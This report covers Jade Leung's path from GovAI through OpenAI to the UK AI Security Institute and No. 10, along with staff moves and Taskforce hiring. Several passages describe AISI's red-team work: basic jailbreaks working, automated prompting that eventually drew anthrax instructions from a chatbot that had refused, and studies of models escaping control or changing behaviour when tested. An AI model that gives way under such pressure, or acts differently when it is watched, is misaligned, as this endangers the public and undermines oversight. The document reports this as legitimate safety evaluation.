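Leung wrote the thesis while helping to build GovAI. A profile from her student years, the University of Oxford's *Showing articles associated with Jade Leung*, describes her as a researcher and head of partnerships with a particular interest in private firms as "governance actors". By this she meant that companies help govern AI as well as being governed.

She was head of research and partnerships by February 2019. In a talk at Cambridge that month, *Who do we want to control human-level AI?*, Leung (2019) asked whether people would rather the American government, Google, the Chinese government or Baidu had access to human-level AI. She was also working with Fischer, Cullen O'Keefe and Dafoe on what influence the American government has over AI companies, according to slides by Dafoe (2019).

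According to UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to the prime minister*, Leung spent almost three years in the GovAI job and joined OpenAI in 2021. GovAI grew from almost nothing while she was there.

In January 2021 Matt Clifford interviewed Leung for more than two hours on his podcast (Clifford 2021, *Jade Leung*). He called her thesis "superb" and discussed with her what the history of technology implied for AI. Clifford later advised the Taskforce, so at least one of its advisers had known Leung's Oxford work for more than two years when she joined. There is no public evidence that he recommended her.

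Leung joined OpenAI as an adviser on governance and policy and became its governance lead in June 2022, according to BusinessCloud. Her work there concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce, she focused mainly on frontier AI regulation, international governance, and safety protocols for the company's upcoming models.

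While at OpenAI, she co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* and *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*. The second paper is closer to her later job, though her share of the work is unclear. Her GovAI profile, which still lists her as an affiliate, also credits her with a chapter on AI in *Futureproof*, which gives policy advice for Britain. She had therefore thought about British policy before joining the government.

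### When she became chief technology officer

Hogarth announced Leung's arrival on 30 October 2023, introducing her by her work at OpenAI and not mentioning GovAI. He suggested that readers who reached the end of his report with "interest and energy to spare" read her thesis, which he said was about the hardest problems in AI governance.

Leung probably joined the Taskforce's research team in October 2023 and became chief technology officer between February and May 2024. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published in May, listed her appointment to that post among AISI's actions since February and noted that she had joined the previous October. Hogarth had given her no title in October, and AISI did not open until 2 November. Billy Perrigo wrote in a TIME profile (2024) that she left OpenAI in October 2023 to become chief technology officer. Later articles that give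 October 2023 for the title seem to have merged the two dates.

Leung took a large pay cut to leave OpenAI, whose models AISI would be testing. She told Perrigo that decisions about how to govern AI should rest with a public body "genuinely representing people", outside the companies that develop it. The Taskforce's announcement did not mention whether she had kept any financial interest in OpenAI.

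### What the job involved

Leung had to recruit staff for a new organisation and design and oversee its evaluations. By May 2024 AISI had more than 30 technical researchers. That spring it announced an office in San Francisco, where many of the people it wanted to hire lived. The same spring it publicly released Inspect, its software for testing models.

Most of the evaluations under Leung measured whether a model could help someone carry out a cyber, biological or chemical attack. In April 2024, AISI ran a set of these on publicly available models. The institute reported that the models could supply potentially harmful knowledge in some fields but did poorly in others. Even basic jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) worked on them.

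The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a later test of safeguards. Four AISI specialists asked a chatbot for the ingredients for anthrax, and it refused. They then used their own program to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually gave full instructions. AISI passes such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness. AISI's cyber tests have also become more demanding. In one, models from Anthropic and OpenAI worked through a 32-step attack on a company's network far faster than the 20 hours a skilled person would usually need.

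Loss of control is harder to test for. In 2024 Perrigo called AISI's tests of whether a model could escape its designers' control "more speculative" than its other tests. A tester can check a recipe against known chemistry, but has no known case of a model permanently escaping control for comparison. By 2026 AISI was also studying whether models notice they are being tested and change their behaviour. Such changes could make any of its other results misleading.

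AISI had completed two tests of unreleased models by September 2024, including one of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. AISI published its findings within a week.

Leung could not make a company fix what her staff found, because AISI is not a regulator. AISI says it has "privileged access" to how companies develop their models, but The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers receive no information about how companies train their leading systems.

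It is unclear how much of the testing was Leung's own work. She shared research leadership with several scientists. Nate Burnikell, a civil servant, led the technical research and evaluation teams for part of her time there.

### Adviser to Starmer and Burnham

Clifford became Keir Starmer's AI adviser after Labour won the 2024 election. Markson (2025) wrote in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* that Clifford left at the end of July 2025 for personal reasons and that Leung replaced him two weeks later. According to the government's notice, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), she reported directly to Starmer and the technology secretary and split her time between No. 10 and AISI.

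Her new job covered much more than safety. According to the notice, she was to help Britain benefit from AI and prepare for its effects, with particular emphasis on economic growth. She helped secure an agreement on AI with Ukraine and set up AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages companies to build data centres. She also travelled to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own AI security centre the next year.

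Because Leung held both posts, what AISI learned from its tests could reach the prime minister quickly. Leung was also responsible for examining the leading companies' models while advising a government that wanted those companies to invest in Britain, though no published evidence suggests that this affected a test. A more certain drawback was that AISI now had only part of its chief technology officer's week.

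Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in the summer of 2026 and reorganised the government's work on AI. *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he abolished DSIT. He also set up a new AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, which *AI to power change at the heart of government* (Cabinet Office, 2026) describes as putting AI at the centre of government. This body is separate from Hogarth's 2023 Taskforce of the same name.

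Leung stayed on under Burnham for about two months. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced on 23 September that she would leave both full-time posts at the end of the month because of personal circumstances. She became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the new AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

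The government did not name a new chief technology officer and promised to appoint another prime ministerial adviser "in due course". Downing Street was still looking for an adviser a month later, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026).

### The rest of AISI's leadership

Of the eight people in the table, only Leung has a known post at GovAI. The last column gives each person's latest known position as of early December 2026.

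| Person | Role at AISI | Earlier career | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair from the start | Start-ups and investment | Chair |
| Ollie Ilott | Founding director, until 2025 | Civil Service | Head of Burnham's AI Taskforce |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director, 2025–26 | GCHQ | Returned to GCHQ |
| Henry de Zoete | Director since August 2026 | Politics and a start-up | Director |
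| Nate Burnikell | Chief strategy officer since August 2026 | Civil Service | Chief strategy officer |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer, 2024–26 | GovAI and OpenAI | Vice-chair |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, then chief scientist | OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Chief scientist |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director since 2024 | Oxford neuroscience | Research director |

Hogarth had money and contacts in the industry before he held any official position. He was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the government, when the company was worth a small fraction of what it is today. He told The New York Times that selling "wasn't a trivial decision" because he had a mortgage.

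AISI's directors have all had experience inside government. Ilott had been a researcher at the Institute for Government, worked on Brexit from 2017 to 2020 and then held senior posts in the Cabinet Office and No. 10, according to his official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. He was promoted to interim director general in August 2025, and his responsibilities included AISI. A year later he was chosen to run Burnham's Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

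Beaumont had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, where he ran an AI research lab. His biography, *Interim Director*, also mentions crisis work during terrorist attacks. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* presents his appointment as a sign that AISI was focusing on national security.

De Zoete replaced him in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Long before advising Sunak on AI, de Zoete was digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union, according to Trendall's *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (2026).

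Burnikell's career is the most useful comparison with Leung's. He entered the Civil Service through an internship for students from poorer backgrounds, then joined its graduate scheme, the Fast Stream. Before moving to AI, he worked on the response to COVID-19 and on housing Ukrainian refugees. According to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he was head of safety in the Foundation Model Taskforce and later set AISI's research strategy as deputy director of its research unit. He now helps to run the whole institute, and *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) names him and de Zoete as its directors. A senior job there, even one close to the research, evidently did not require a background in AI governance research.

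Irving had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Summerfield and Yarin Gal, another of AISI's research directors in 2024, were Oxford professors. With these three judging the science, AISI could choose a chief technology officer whose strengths were partly in policy and management.

### What prepared her for AISI

When people in government explained Leung's appointments, they usually cited her work at OpenAI. Hogarth did so in 2023 and mentioned her thesis only as further reading. When Leung became the prime minister's adviser, Clifford praised her experience in "frontier labs, VC [venture capital] and government". He didn't mention Oxford, although he had admired her thesis in 2021. These statements are imperfect evidence, because a job at OpenAI impresses more readers than one at a small research centre, but they suggest what the government thought she would bring.

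Leung's time at OpenAI also prepared her better than Oxford did for running evaluations. She had worked on safety protocols for models that did not yet exist, and she knew how a company decides whether a model is ready to release, which her thesis on aerospace and cryptography could not have taught her. Her experience in building an organisation, which took up much of her time at AISI, more likely came from GovAI. Her research there on the relations between states and companies was also useful at AISI, which depended on companies' cooperation. By the time Starmer appointed her, she had spent nearly two years in government, which probably mattered more for that job than anything she had done at Oxford.

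GovAI may have mattered most by helping Leung get to OpenAI. She went from one governance job to another, and OpenAI had few experienced candidates to choose from in 2021. If GovAI made that move possible, it deserves some indirect credit for her later career in government. But the Taskforce recruited her from a company, more than two years after she left Oxford.

Her career is also poor evidence that GovAI's training programmes work. No published biography lists her as a Seasonal Fellow or a Research Scholar. She helped run GovAI, so her success shows little about what a newcomer could expect after three months or a year there.

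## Movement between GovAI, Oxford and AISI after 2023

Marie Buhl made the best-documented move from GovAI's training programmes to AISI. In 2024 she researched safety cases at GovAI. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given use. The AI Security Institute's page *Marie Buhl* now lists her as a research scientist.

Buhl finished her degree at Oxford in June 2022 and worked at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, until July 2024, according to The Org's page *Marie Buhl*. She had no known part in the events of 2023. Her move and the others that followed AISI's launch came too late to explain how quickly the government built the Taskforce.

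### Buhl's work on safety cases

Buhl joined GovAI as a winter fellow in early 2024 and studied how developers could show that a model was safe before releasing it. She then worked at the think tank IAPS, according to IAPS's *Marie Buhl*, and returned to GovAI as a Research Scholar in July.

That October, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, proposed that AI developers borrow a method long used in nuclear power and aviation. A developer would write a safety case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. An independent reviewer would then look for holes in it before the company's board or a regulator decided. A safety case has four parts:

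- objectives, which state what counts as safe enough;
- arguments that the system meets them;
- evidence for those arguments;
- a scope, which states the conditions under which the argument holds.

The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that there was little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Critics in other industries had also warned that safety cases can create false confidence, because they are hard to write well and hard to review.

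A month later Buhl published a more detailed example with AISI. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, showed how a developer could argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it isn't capable enough. Three of the seven authors were at GovAI and four at AISI. In their template, the developer works through three steps:

1. Identify the easiest ways the model could help an attacker. It might, for example, make someone without security training as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice at finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure.
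2. Turn each of these into tasks that testers can set, such as hacking puzzles, and give evidence that the tasks are good stand-ins for real attacks.
3. Test the model on the tasks, alone or with human users, and compare the results with what an apprentice can do.

If the model can't help with the easiest attacks, it probably can't help with harder ones. Each step depends on assumptions that may be wrong, and Goemans and colleagues wanted developers to write these down so others could challenge them.

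Buhl's October paper included an illustrative case that defined unacceptable risk as an annual chance of at least one in ten million of an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The November template had no such threshold because nobody could reliably measure a frontier model's risk against one.

The argument from lack of ability suited the models of 2024, but it is much harder to make now that leading models can complete AISI's 32-step network attack.

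### What AISI was already planning

AISI was interested in safety cases before Buhl arrived. In *Safety cases at AISI*, a plan that her October paper cites, the institute said it wanted to be a "hub for research" on the subject. It planned to sketch parts of safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed, concentrating on the risk that people lose control of them. It had already started work with Apollo Research, Redwood Research, GovAI and two leading AI companies, among others. GovAI's part was to study the types of evidence that a safety case can use.

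Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, recalls in *Reflections on AISI* that the institute set up a safety case team shortly after he joined. He officially started in April 2024, three months before Buhl became a Research Scholar. At first, safety cases took up about 80% of his technical advisory work.

Buhl brought knowledge of how companies and regulators might use a safety case. Her October paper distinguished safety cases, which cover one model, from safety frameworks, a company's general policies for managing dangerous models. It proposed that companies write safety cases to show that they had followed their frameworks. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post she co-wrote on AISI's website, made much the same argument. Two of her three co-authors, Benjamin Hilton and Irving, had worked with her on the cyber template.

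The post carries a notice that AISI changed its name on 14 February 2025, so it was probably published before then. If so, Buhl was working at AISI within about three months of the November paper and before her year as a scholar ended. She may have gone there on secondment first, since GovAI lent staff to AISI in 2024.

AISI now lists the cyber template among its own publications, under Buhl, Korbak and colleagues. The entry names Buhl and the four AISI authors but omits the other two GovAI authors, including the lead author, Arthur Goemans. Readers who find the template there would probably think it was AISI's work alone.

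Later research on safety cases drew on more than GovAI's work. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) cites both of Buhl's GovAI papers and *AI safety via debate*, which Irving co-wrote in 2018, five years before AISI existed.

### Other moves from GovAI

GovAI's annual reports list some of the places its people went, but not who went or how many went to each. The table combines what GovAI reported for 2024 and 2025.

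| Group | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Former fellows, government | DSIT, EU AI Office, US Department of Commerce | AISI |
| Former fellows, elsewhere | RAND, Future of Life Institute, French Center for AI Safety, Google DeepMind, Frontier Model Forum | Foundation for American Innovation, Institute for Law and AI, Safe AI Forum, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Frontier Model Forum |
| Former Research Scholars | EU AI Office, Demos, Google DeepMind | AISI, CLTR, Microsoft |
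| Staff on secondment | DSIT, AISI, OECD | DSIT, OECD |

GovAI chose these examples, so a missing name doesn't prove that nobody went there. Buhl alone could account for AISI's place among the scholars' destinations in 2025.

GovAI hosted 14 Research Scholars in 2024 and 15 in 2025. The Seasonal Fellowship grew much faster, with about 18,000 applications in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2024. GovAI gives the number of fellows in 2025 as both 74 and 81, but only 81 fits the 125% growth it reports.

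About 60% of former GovAI fellows had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. Most of the others were in graduate education, temporary posts or other fields. GovAI has built its first comprehensive database of alumni careers to improve how it selects and supports fellows. A count from that database would show how many alumni have gone to AISI.

### From government to GovAI

John Lidiard, the former government policy adviser, moved from AISI to GovAI, where he was one of 11 new Research Scholars in 2025 and works on British AI policy. GovAI writes that he "supported the delivery" of AISI's misuse evaluations. This wording and his training in English and international security suggest that he helped to organise the tests rather than design them.

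Oliver Ritchie, the former Treasury adviser, made a similar move earlier. According to IAPS's *2025 AI Policy Fellows*, he worked on frontier AI regulation and government relations at GovAI before becoming a senior fellow at IAPS. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, which he co-wrote at GovAI, proposed a new regulator for advanced AI.

Someone who has spent years in Whitehall is likely to know more than GovAI's own secondees about which proposals a department could carry out.

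### The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative

Two people who helped create AISI later became visiting fellows at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which Robert Trager of GovAI co-directs. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at the initiative, also sits on GovAI's board.

Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI, left Downing Street in July 2024. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists him as a senior adviser and visiting fellow. In March 2026 he returned to government in a part-time civil service post as DSIT's adviser on AI and investment, and kept his Oxford fellowship. His job was to attract investment and help British technology companies grow, and he was also expected to contribute to AI policy.

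Trendall reported that DSIT would not say how many hours de Zoete would work, what it would pay him, or whether it had advertised the post or considered anyone else. The department said only that it had followed the recruitment rules. De Zoete described himself as an investor in more than a hundred start-ups, so the question of outside interests was more pressing than for most academics. UKTN reported that he became AISI's director five months later. It is unclear whether he still holds the fellowship.

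Nitarshan Rajkumar, the researcher Hogarth found at DSIT in 2023, also went to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative after leaving government, as a research fellow. The initiative says he helped to lead the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as GovAI's Markus Anderljung did. The two also co-wrote a January 2025 paper on the technical systems that AI agents will need. By November 2025, according to GovAI, Rajkumar was working on international policy at Anthropic, a company whose models AISI tests.

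The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also recruits people with no connection to AISI. Its *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* lists Reed Schuler, who had advised the American climate envoy John Kerry, among the newcomers.

AISI is also linked to Oxford through the university's science departments. Xander Davies leads AISI's red-teaming group, which attacks the safeguards on AI models to find their weaknesses. He is also a doctoral student at Oxford under Yarin Gal, according to MATS's *Xander Davies*. Neither GovAI nor the Oxford Martin initiative is involved in that arrangement.

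### AISI projects for GovAI fellows

GovAI created an "applied track" for its 2026 summer fellowship because employers increasingly wanted people to run programmes, manage research, organise events and handle communications. Fellows on this track have experience in such work and spend three months on a practical project instead of a research paper. They attend the same kinds of seminars and Q&A sessions as the research fellows.

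GovAI and its partner organisations propose the projects. GovAI says past proposals have come from organisations including AISI, the Oxford Martin initiative and Coefficient Giving, which was GovAI's largest funder under its former name. GovAI doesn't describe AISI's projects or say whether any fellows later got jobs there.

The arrangement lets AISI try out a fellow's work without hiring them, and lets the fellow learn what the institute needs. In 2025 GovAI counted fellows' pay among its own staff costs. If it does the same for the applied track, GovAI's donors are paying for work requested by a government body.

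GovAI's move to an office in King's Cross, London, in 2025 made such contacts easier. Its leaders also expected the city to offer more potential recruits and closer contact with other non-profits. That November GovAI held an event there to mark two years since the Bletchley summit. The speakers included Jade Leung, by then the prime minister's AI adviser, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. De Zoete and Rajkumar joined a panel with the head of Faculty, which had worked for the Taskforce in 2023.

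### Shared methods and shared assumptions

Supporters of these exchanges argue that government needs the expertise. Ben Garfinkel wrote in GovAI's report on 2025 that expertise and staffing in government bodies were "normally uncomfortably scarce", and that GovAI's programmes help relieve the shortage. When de Zoete returned to DSIT, the Labour MP Josh Simons called him "exactly what we need more of", although de Zoete had worked for Conservative governments.

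Four AISI researchers had written a paper with Buhl before the institute hired her, so it knew the quality of her work and she could start without learning a new subject. This probably made hiring her quicker and less risky, though AISI has not published how it recruited her. Joint work also gives AISI and GovAI a common method. In November 2024 they held a conference on AI companies' safety frameworks, with about 100 participants and 51 accepted papers.

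In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who work in a centre for safe AI systems at the University of York, criticised the research on safety cases from GovAI, AISI and others. In established industries, they argued, engineers develop a safety case throughout a system's life, from the first design decisions until they retire it. An aircraft's safety, for example, depends on decisions engineers make while designing it as well as on how it performs in tests. They argued that AI safety cases mostly look at a finished model and treat it as safe if tests find no dangerous abilities.

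They also found that the joint cyber template is missing the argument that should connect one of its claims to the evidence. The claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk of new kinds of cyberattack, and the evidence includes proof that the developer monitors for attacks.

Some of this criticism is a little harsh. Goemans and colleagues said that decisions before release also mattered and that they had chosen to cover only one part of a full safety case. They also borrowed from templates for self-driving vehicles, and thought that methods from other industries might not suit frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues acknowledged that Buhl's October paper briefly discussed safety over a system's whole life. But the main objection is still valid, because a test can miss an ability that a developer could have prevented in training.

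Feakins and colleagues did not discuss people changing jobs, and the same weaknesses could have spread through published papers alone. Staff moves could make those weaknesses harder to notice, since a researcher who helped develop a method at GovAI is unlikely to be its strongest critic at AISI.

Irving described a similar problem in AI companies. He wrote that a "dose of groupthink", along with the companies' particular strengths and culture, kept their safety research within a narrow range. He thought independent organisations could explore other approaches. He counted AISI among these organisations and did not apply the criticism to its ties with GovAI. He now plans to leave AISI to start an alignment research non-profit in the San Francisco Bay Area, while continuing to advise the institute.

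By the same reasoning, however, an organisation that writes papers with AISI, lends it staff and hopes to place its fellows there has reasons to soften its criticism of it. This matters more as people question AISI's role. In October 2026, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether it was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

AISI could reduce the risk by drawing on more fields rather than hiring fewer people from GovAI. Feakins and colleagues wanted safety engineers and frontier AI specialists to work together more closely. AISI's original plan mentioned talks with system safety researchers but named no partners from that field.

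## Why the government could hire so quickly

When Ian Hogarth arrived at DSIT in June 2023, the department's one frontier AI researcher had three years of experience. Eleven weeks later the Taskforce's researchers had more than 50 years of experience between them, and after 18 weeks they had 150. By May 2024 AISI had taken on more than 30 technical researchers.

Hogarth used combined years of experience as his public measure of progress. He gave no headcount for the research team until February 2024.

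| Date | Combined years of experience | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 September 2023 | More than 50 | Not published |
| 30 October 2023 | 150 | Not published |
| Early February 2024 | 168 | 23 |
| May 2024 | Not published | More than 30 |

The February figures give an average of about 7.3 years of experience per researcher. If earlier recruits had the same average, the Taskforce had about seven researchers in early September and about 20 at the end of October. The fiftyfold growth in experience over 18 weeks therefore took only about 20 people. Hiring them was still fast for a government department, but a few well-connected recruiters could have found many of them.

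The team's combined experience also grew unevenly, by about four years a week up to early September, 14 a week in the seven weeks before the summit, and between one and two a week over the next three months. Hogarth wrote that he had spent the period after the summit consolidating the team. In that period, David Krueger returned to academia and Rumman Chowdhury gave up her planned role as a research director, which would have lowered the total if Hogarth had counted them.

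In September Hogarth had said he planned to expand the team "by another order of magnitude", which meant to about 500 years of combined experience, the measure he used. He set no deadline, but by January the total was only a third of that.

### What "years of experience" hides

The measure doesn't separate full-time from part-time staff. Yarin Gal kept his post at Oxford, and the Taskforce also had secondees. If Hogarth counted all their years in full, the total rose faster than the amount of work the team could do.

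Hogarth also didn't define frontier AI experience. A professor's early work on smaller models might count, and so might a governance specialist's time at an AI company. One senior person could change the total noticeably. He credited Geoffrey Irving, for example, with eight years in machine learning, more than twice the department's total in June 2023.

In its second progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce attributed the 150 years to its own research team. But it wrote that the "research team and partners" had published hundreds of papers, so the number of papers shows little about the people it employed.

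The starting figure of one researcher was accurate, but it made the later growth look more impressive. It left out DSIT's policy staff, whom Matt Clifford praised to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee as an "extraordinary talent base". Hogarth also counted the weeks from his own arrival, eight weeks after ministers had funded the Taskforce.

Later headcounts vary for similar reasons. *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, a job advert from before the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, puts its staff at around 250, including civil servants. The institute now counts more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times was probably using the technical figure when it put the whole workforce at roughly 100 in May 2026.

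### Sunak's backing and the Vaccine Taskforce

Ministers modelled the Taskforce on the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce. In *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, published in April 2023, the UK government promised that the Taskforce would have an expert chair and report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. In June the government added that it would have the same "agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce. In theory this speeds up hiring because a chair with authority can make decisions without waiting for several layers of officials, and other departments are reluctant to obstruct someone who reports to the prime minister.

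Sunak released Ollie Ilott, a senior member of his own office, to run the Taskforce, and persuaded the heads of three AI companies to promise access to their models. He also called a summit for November, which gave everyone a deadline. The Taskforce recruited experienced people fastest in the weeks just before the summit.

The reporting line alone did much less to speed up hiring. It formally existed from 24 April, but DSIT still had only one frontier researcher when Hogarth arrived in June. This evidence is limited because the Taskforce had no chair in those weeks and initially planned to spend the money on infrastructure and public services. Clifford was advising ministers on how to set up the Taskforce.

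The Taskforce also had less freedom than the phrase "start-up inside government" might suggest. According to its first progress report, it "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". DSIT's top official was accountable for its spending, which was subject to the usual Treasury controls.

Markson (2026) reported in *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce* that the Cabinet Office cited the vaccine model again for Andy Burnham's new AI Taskforce. This shows that ministers still admire the model, but not how much it helped Hogarth to recruit.

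### £100 million and a pay ceiling

Emran Mian, the DSIT director general, told MPs that the £100 million covered two financial years, or about £50 million a year. Researchers' salaries used little of this. The most that AISI now pays anyone below its senior leaders is £145,000. Thirty people on that salary would cost £4.35 million a year, less than a tenth of the budget, before pensions and other employment costs.

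The Taskforce could therefore afford many more researchers than it hired, but it was limited in how much it could offer each one. TIME's article *Ian Hogarth* (2023) reports that the world's leading machine-learning researchers could earn salaries of up to several million dollars a year. OpenAI had raised $300 million in a single funding round in April 2023.

The government did pay these recruits far more than most civil servants. The Stack reported that AISI's first job adverts offered between £85,000 and £135,000, when the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000. AISI's *Research Scientist*, a later advert, shows how it reached such figures. It divides each salary into ordinary base pay and a "technical talent allowance":

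| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | £42,495 | £42,505–£52,505 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £55,805 | £49,195–£59,195 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £68,770 | £56,230–£66,230 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £68,770 | £76,230 | £145,000 |

The level 7 figures come from JobLeads' *Research Engineer- Control Team*, an advert that also places the job outside the government's standard pay framework for digital staff. Levels 4 to 6 cover exactly the range in AISI's first adverts, so the allowance probably existed by November 2023. It is less certain that the Taskforce was already using it in July.

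Hogarth gave two different accounts of how much pay mattered. In the September TIME profile, he said that neither his budget nor competition from large technology companies had been a barrier, because a "community of researchers" had been waiting for a chance to do this kind of public service. By the end of October, the Taskforce was calling recruiting leading researchers its "hardest challenge" and admitting that it couldn't compete on pay. Both could be true if the most willing people joined first. He was also trying to attract recruits on both occasions, and may have changed his pitch.

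Money probably improved the resources for the work more than it sped up hiring. The Taskforce arranged computing power through No. 10's data science team and helped to launch Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. It could also pay outside firms. Long-term funding had no obvious effect on the pace of hiring. Ministers promised in November to maintain the same level of funding until the end of the decade, but the growth in experience then slowed.

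### Ilott's team and the hiring rules

Civil servants handled most of the work of bringing interested researchers into government. In the first progress report, Hogarth wrote that building the team of civil servants had been as important as building the technical team, and that Ilott was known for his ability to recruit.

Ilott can't have been responsible for the whole increase. Hogarth was already hiring with Nitarshan Rajkumar in July, and the team had more than 50 years of combined experience by the time Hogarth announced Ilott's appointment on 7 September. The team added the next 100 years of experience after that announcement, when the Taskforce was also better known and had a summit to prepare for.

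The high salaries complicated hiring, because departments need the Civil Service Commission's approval to appoint anyone on a director's salary without an open competition. A research engineer with no staff to manage could therefore need the same approval as a senior official.

The Civil Service Commission let DSIT hire quickly by giving it a "class approval". The Commission's *Annual Report 2023/24* records that DSIT asked for help before the summit because it needed rare skills urgently and didn't know how long it would need them. The Commission let it make a set number of specialist appointments at directors' pay or above. The Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) explains that a department with a class approval can make such appointments before it has identified the individuals, without a separate application for each one.

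The class approval mainly saved time. The Commission considered 403 individual requests for exceptions in 2023/24 and approved 402 of them, so DSIT would very likely have got permission anyway, but a researcher with another offer might not have waited for it. The report gives no date for the approval and no number of posts, so it's unclear whether the approval helped hire the people who brought the first 50 years of experience or only those who brought the next 100.

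Candidates in this field expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission also says there that it piloted class approvals with AISI, which approached it in 2024. This doesn't quite fit its annual report, which describes a class approval for the Taskforce before the summit. The later pilot may have extended that arrangement.

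In return for faster hiring, the Commission limited the types of role and required technical and behavioural interviews. It also monitored the appointments and raised DSIT's allowance as its confidence grew. It has since used the same approach with other organisations. Jade Leung credited the process with helping AISI compete for sought-after specialists, though she and the Commission both had reason to present it as a success.

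AISI still relies on these exceptions. The Commission's list for mid-2025 names 15 people AISI appointed for 24 months at directors' pay or grade. Most had technical jobs, such as research engineer or software engineer. The 15 include Shahar Avin, the Cambridge researcher who had planned to join on secondment the year before, and Benjamin Hilton, who wrote about safety cases with Marie Buhl.

Exceptions are fairly common in the Civil Service as a whole. The Civil Service Commission (2024) counted 6,977 exceptions among 98,328 appointments in 2023/24, or about 7%. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request shows 13 exceptions in July 2024 and three between 1 and 30 August. DSIT said this was typical for the department, and that many of its recent exceptions were for technical staff at AISI.

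The hiring rules let the government employ people quickly once it had found them, but they don't explain why those people wanted to join.

### Contacts and public appeals

Hogarth had invested in more than 50 AI companies, and ministers cited his connections when they appointed him. That April, he had published an essay in the Financial Times about the dangers of a race towards "God-like" AI. Researchers who shared this concern would have known who he was and had some reason to trust him. Clifford had contacts among start-up founders through his company, Entrepreneur First.

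Other people recruited on the Taskforce's behalf. On a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, Hogarth learned that researchers he hadn't known about were urging their contacts to join. News of later vacancies also spread through effective altruism circles. *Jobs at the AI Safety Institute*, a post on the EA Forum, drew attention to more than 20 roles.

The Taskforce also invited applications openly in both its progress reports, and it had a form for expressions of interest. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* describes two LinkedIn adverts from that autumn. The Taskforce wanted a senior research engineer with "excellent knowledge" of training, adjusting and evaluating the latest models, and a senior software engineer with experience of building large and secure systems. Neither description fits someone whose main training was a three-month fellowship in AI policy.

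Each well-known recruit probably made the next one easier to persuade. In July 2023 a potential recruit told Hogarth and Rajkumar that they might hire some good people but would probably never get someone like Irving. Seven months later Hogarth announced that Irving was joining.

Irving's reasons for joining, given in *Why I joined AISI*, have little to do with Hogarth's contacts. He thought safety was progressing too slowly compared with AI, and that governments could help companies coordinate instead of racing. Few senior researchers did technical work connected to policy, so he expected to have more influence at AISI than on a company's safety team. He also worried that safety research inside a company can speed up AI development. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought AISI was the better choice.

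His account supports the Taskforce's claim that it could compete on mission, but it is limited evidence because he wrote it to encourage others to apply and started in April 2024, when AISI already had a reputation. The people who joined in July 2023 took a bigger risk. The Taskforce hasn't published how they heard about their jobs, so outsiders can't tell how many came through personal contacts and how many answered an advert.

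### London's AI companies and their models

DeepMind, a major AI company, started in London in 2010, long before the Taskforce existed. Clifford told MPs that every company able to train the largest models was in the United States, London or China. A researcher at Google DeepMind could join the government without moving house or applying for a new visa. The Taskforce's early recruits included people with experience at DeepMind, and Irving came from there too.

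But DeepMind also competed for the same people and could pay them more. London did not have enough candidates for AISI. *Our fourth progress report* (AI Security Institute, 2024) announced a San Francisco office, intended partly to recruit from a wider pool. Several of the research groups that had supplied the Taskforce's first staff were in California.

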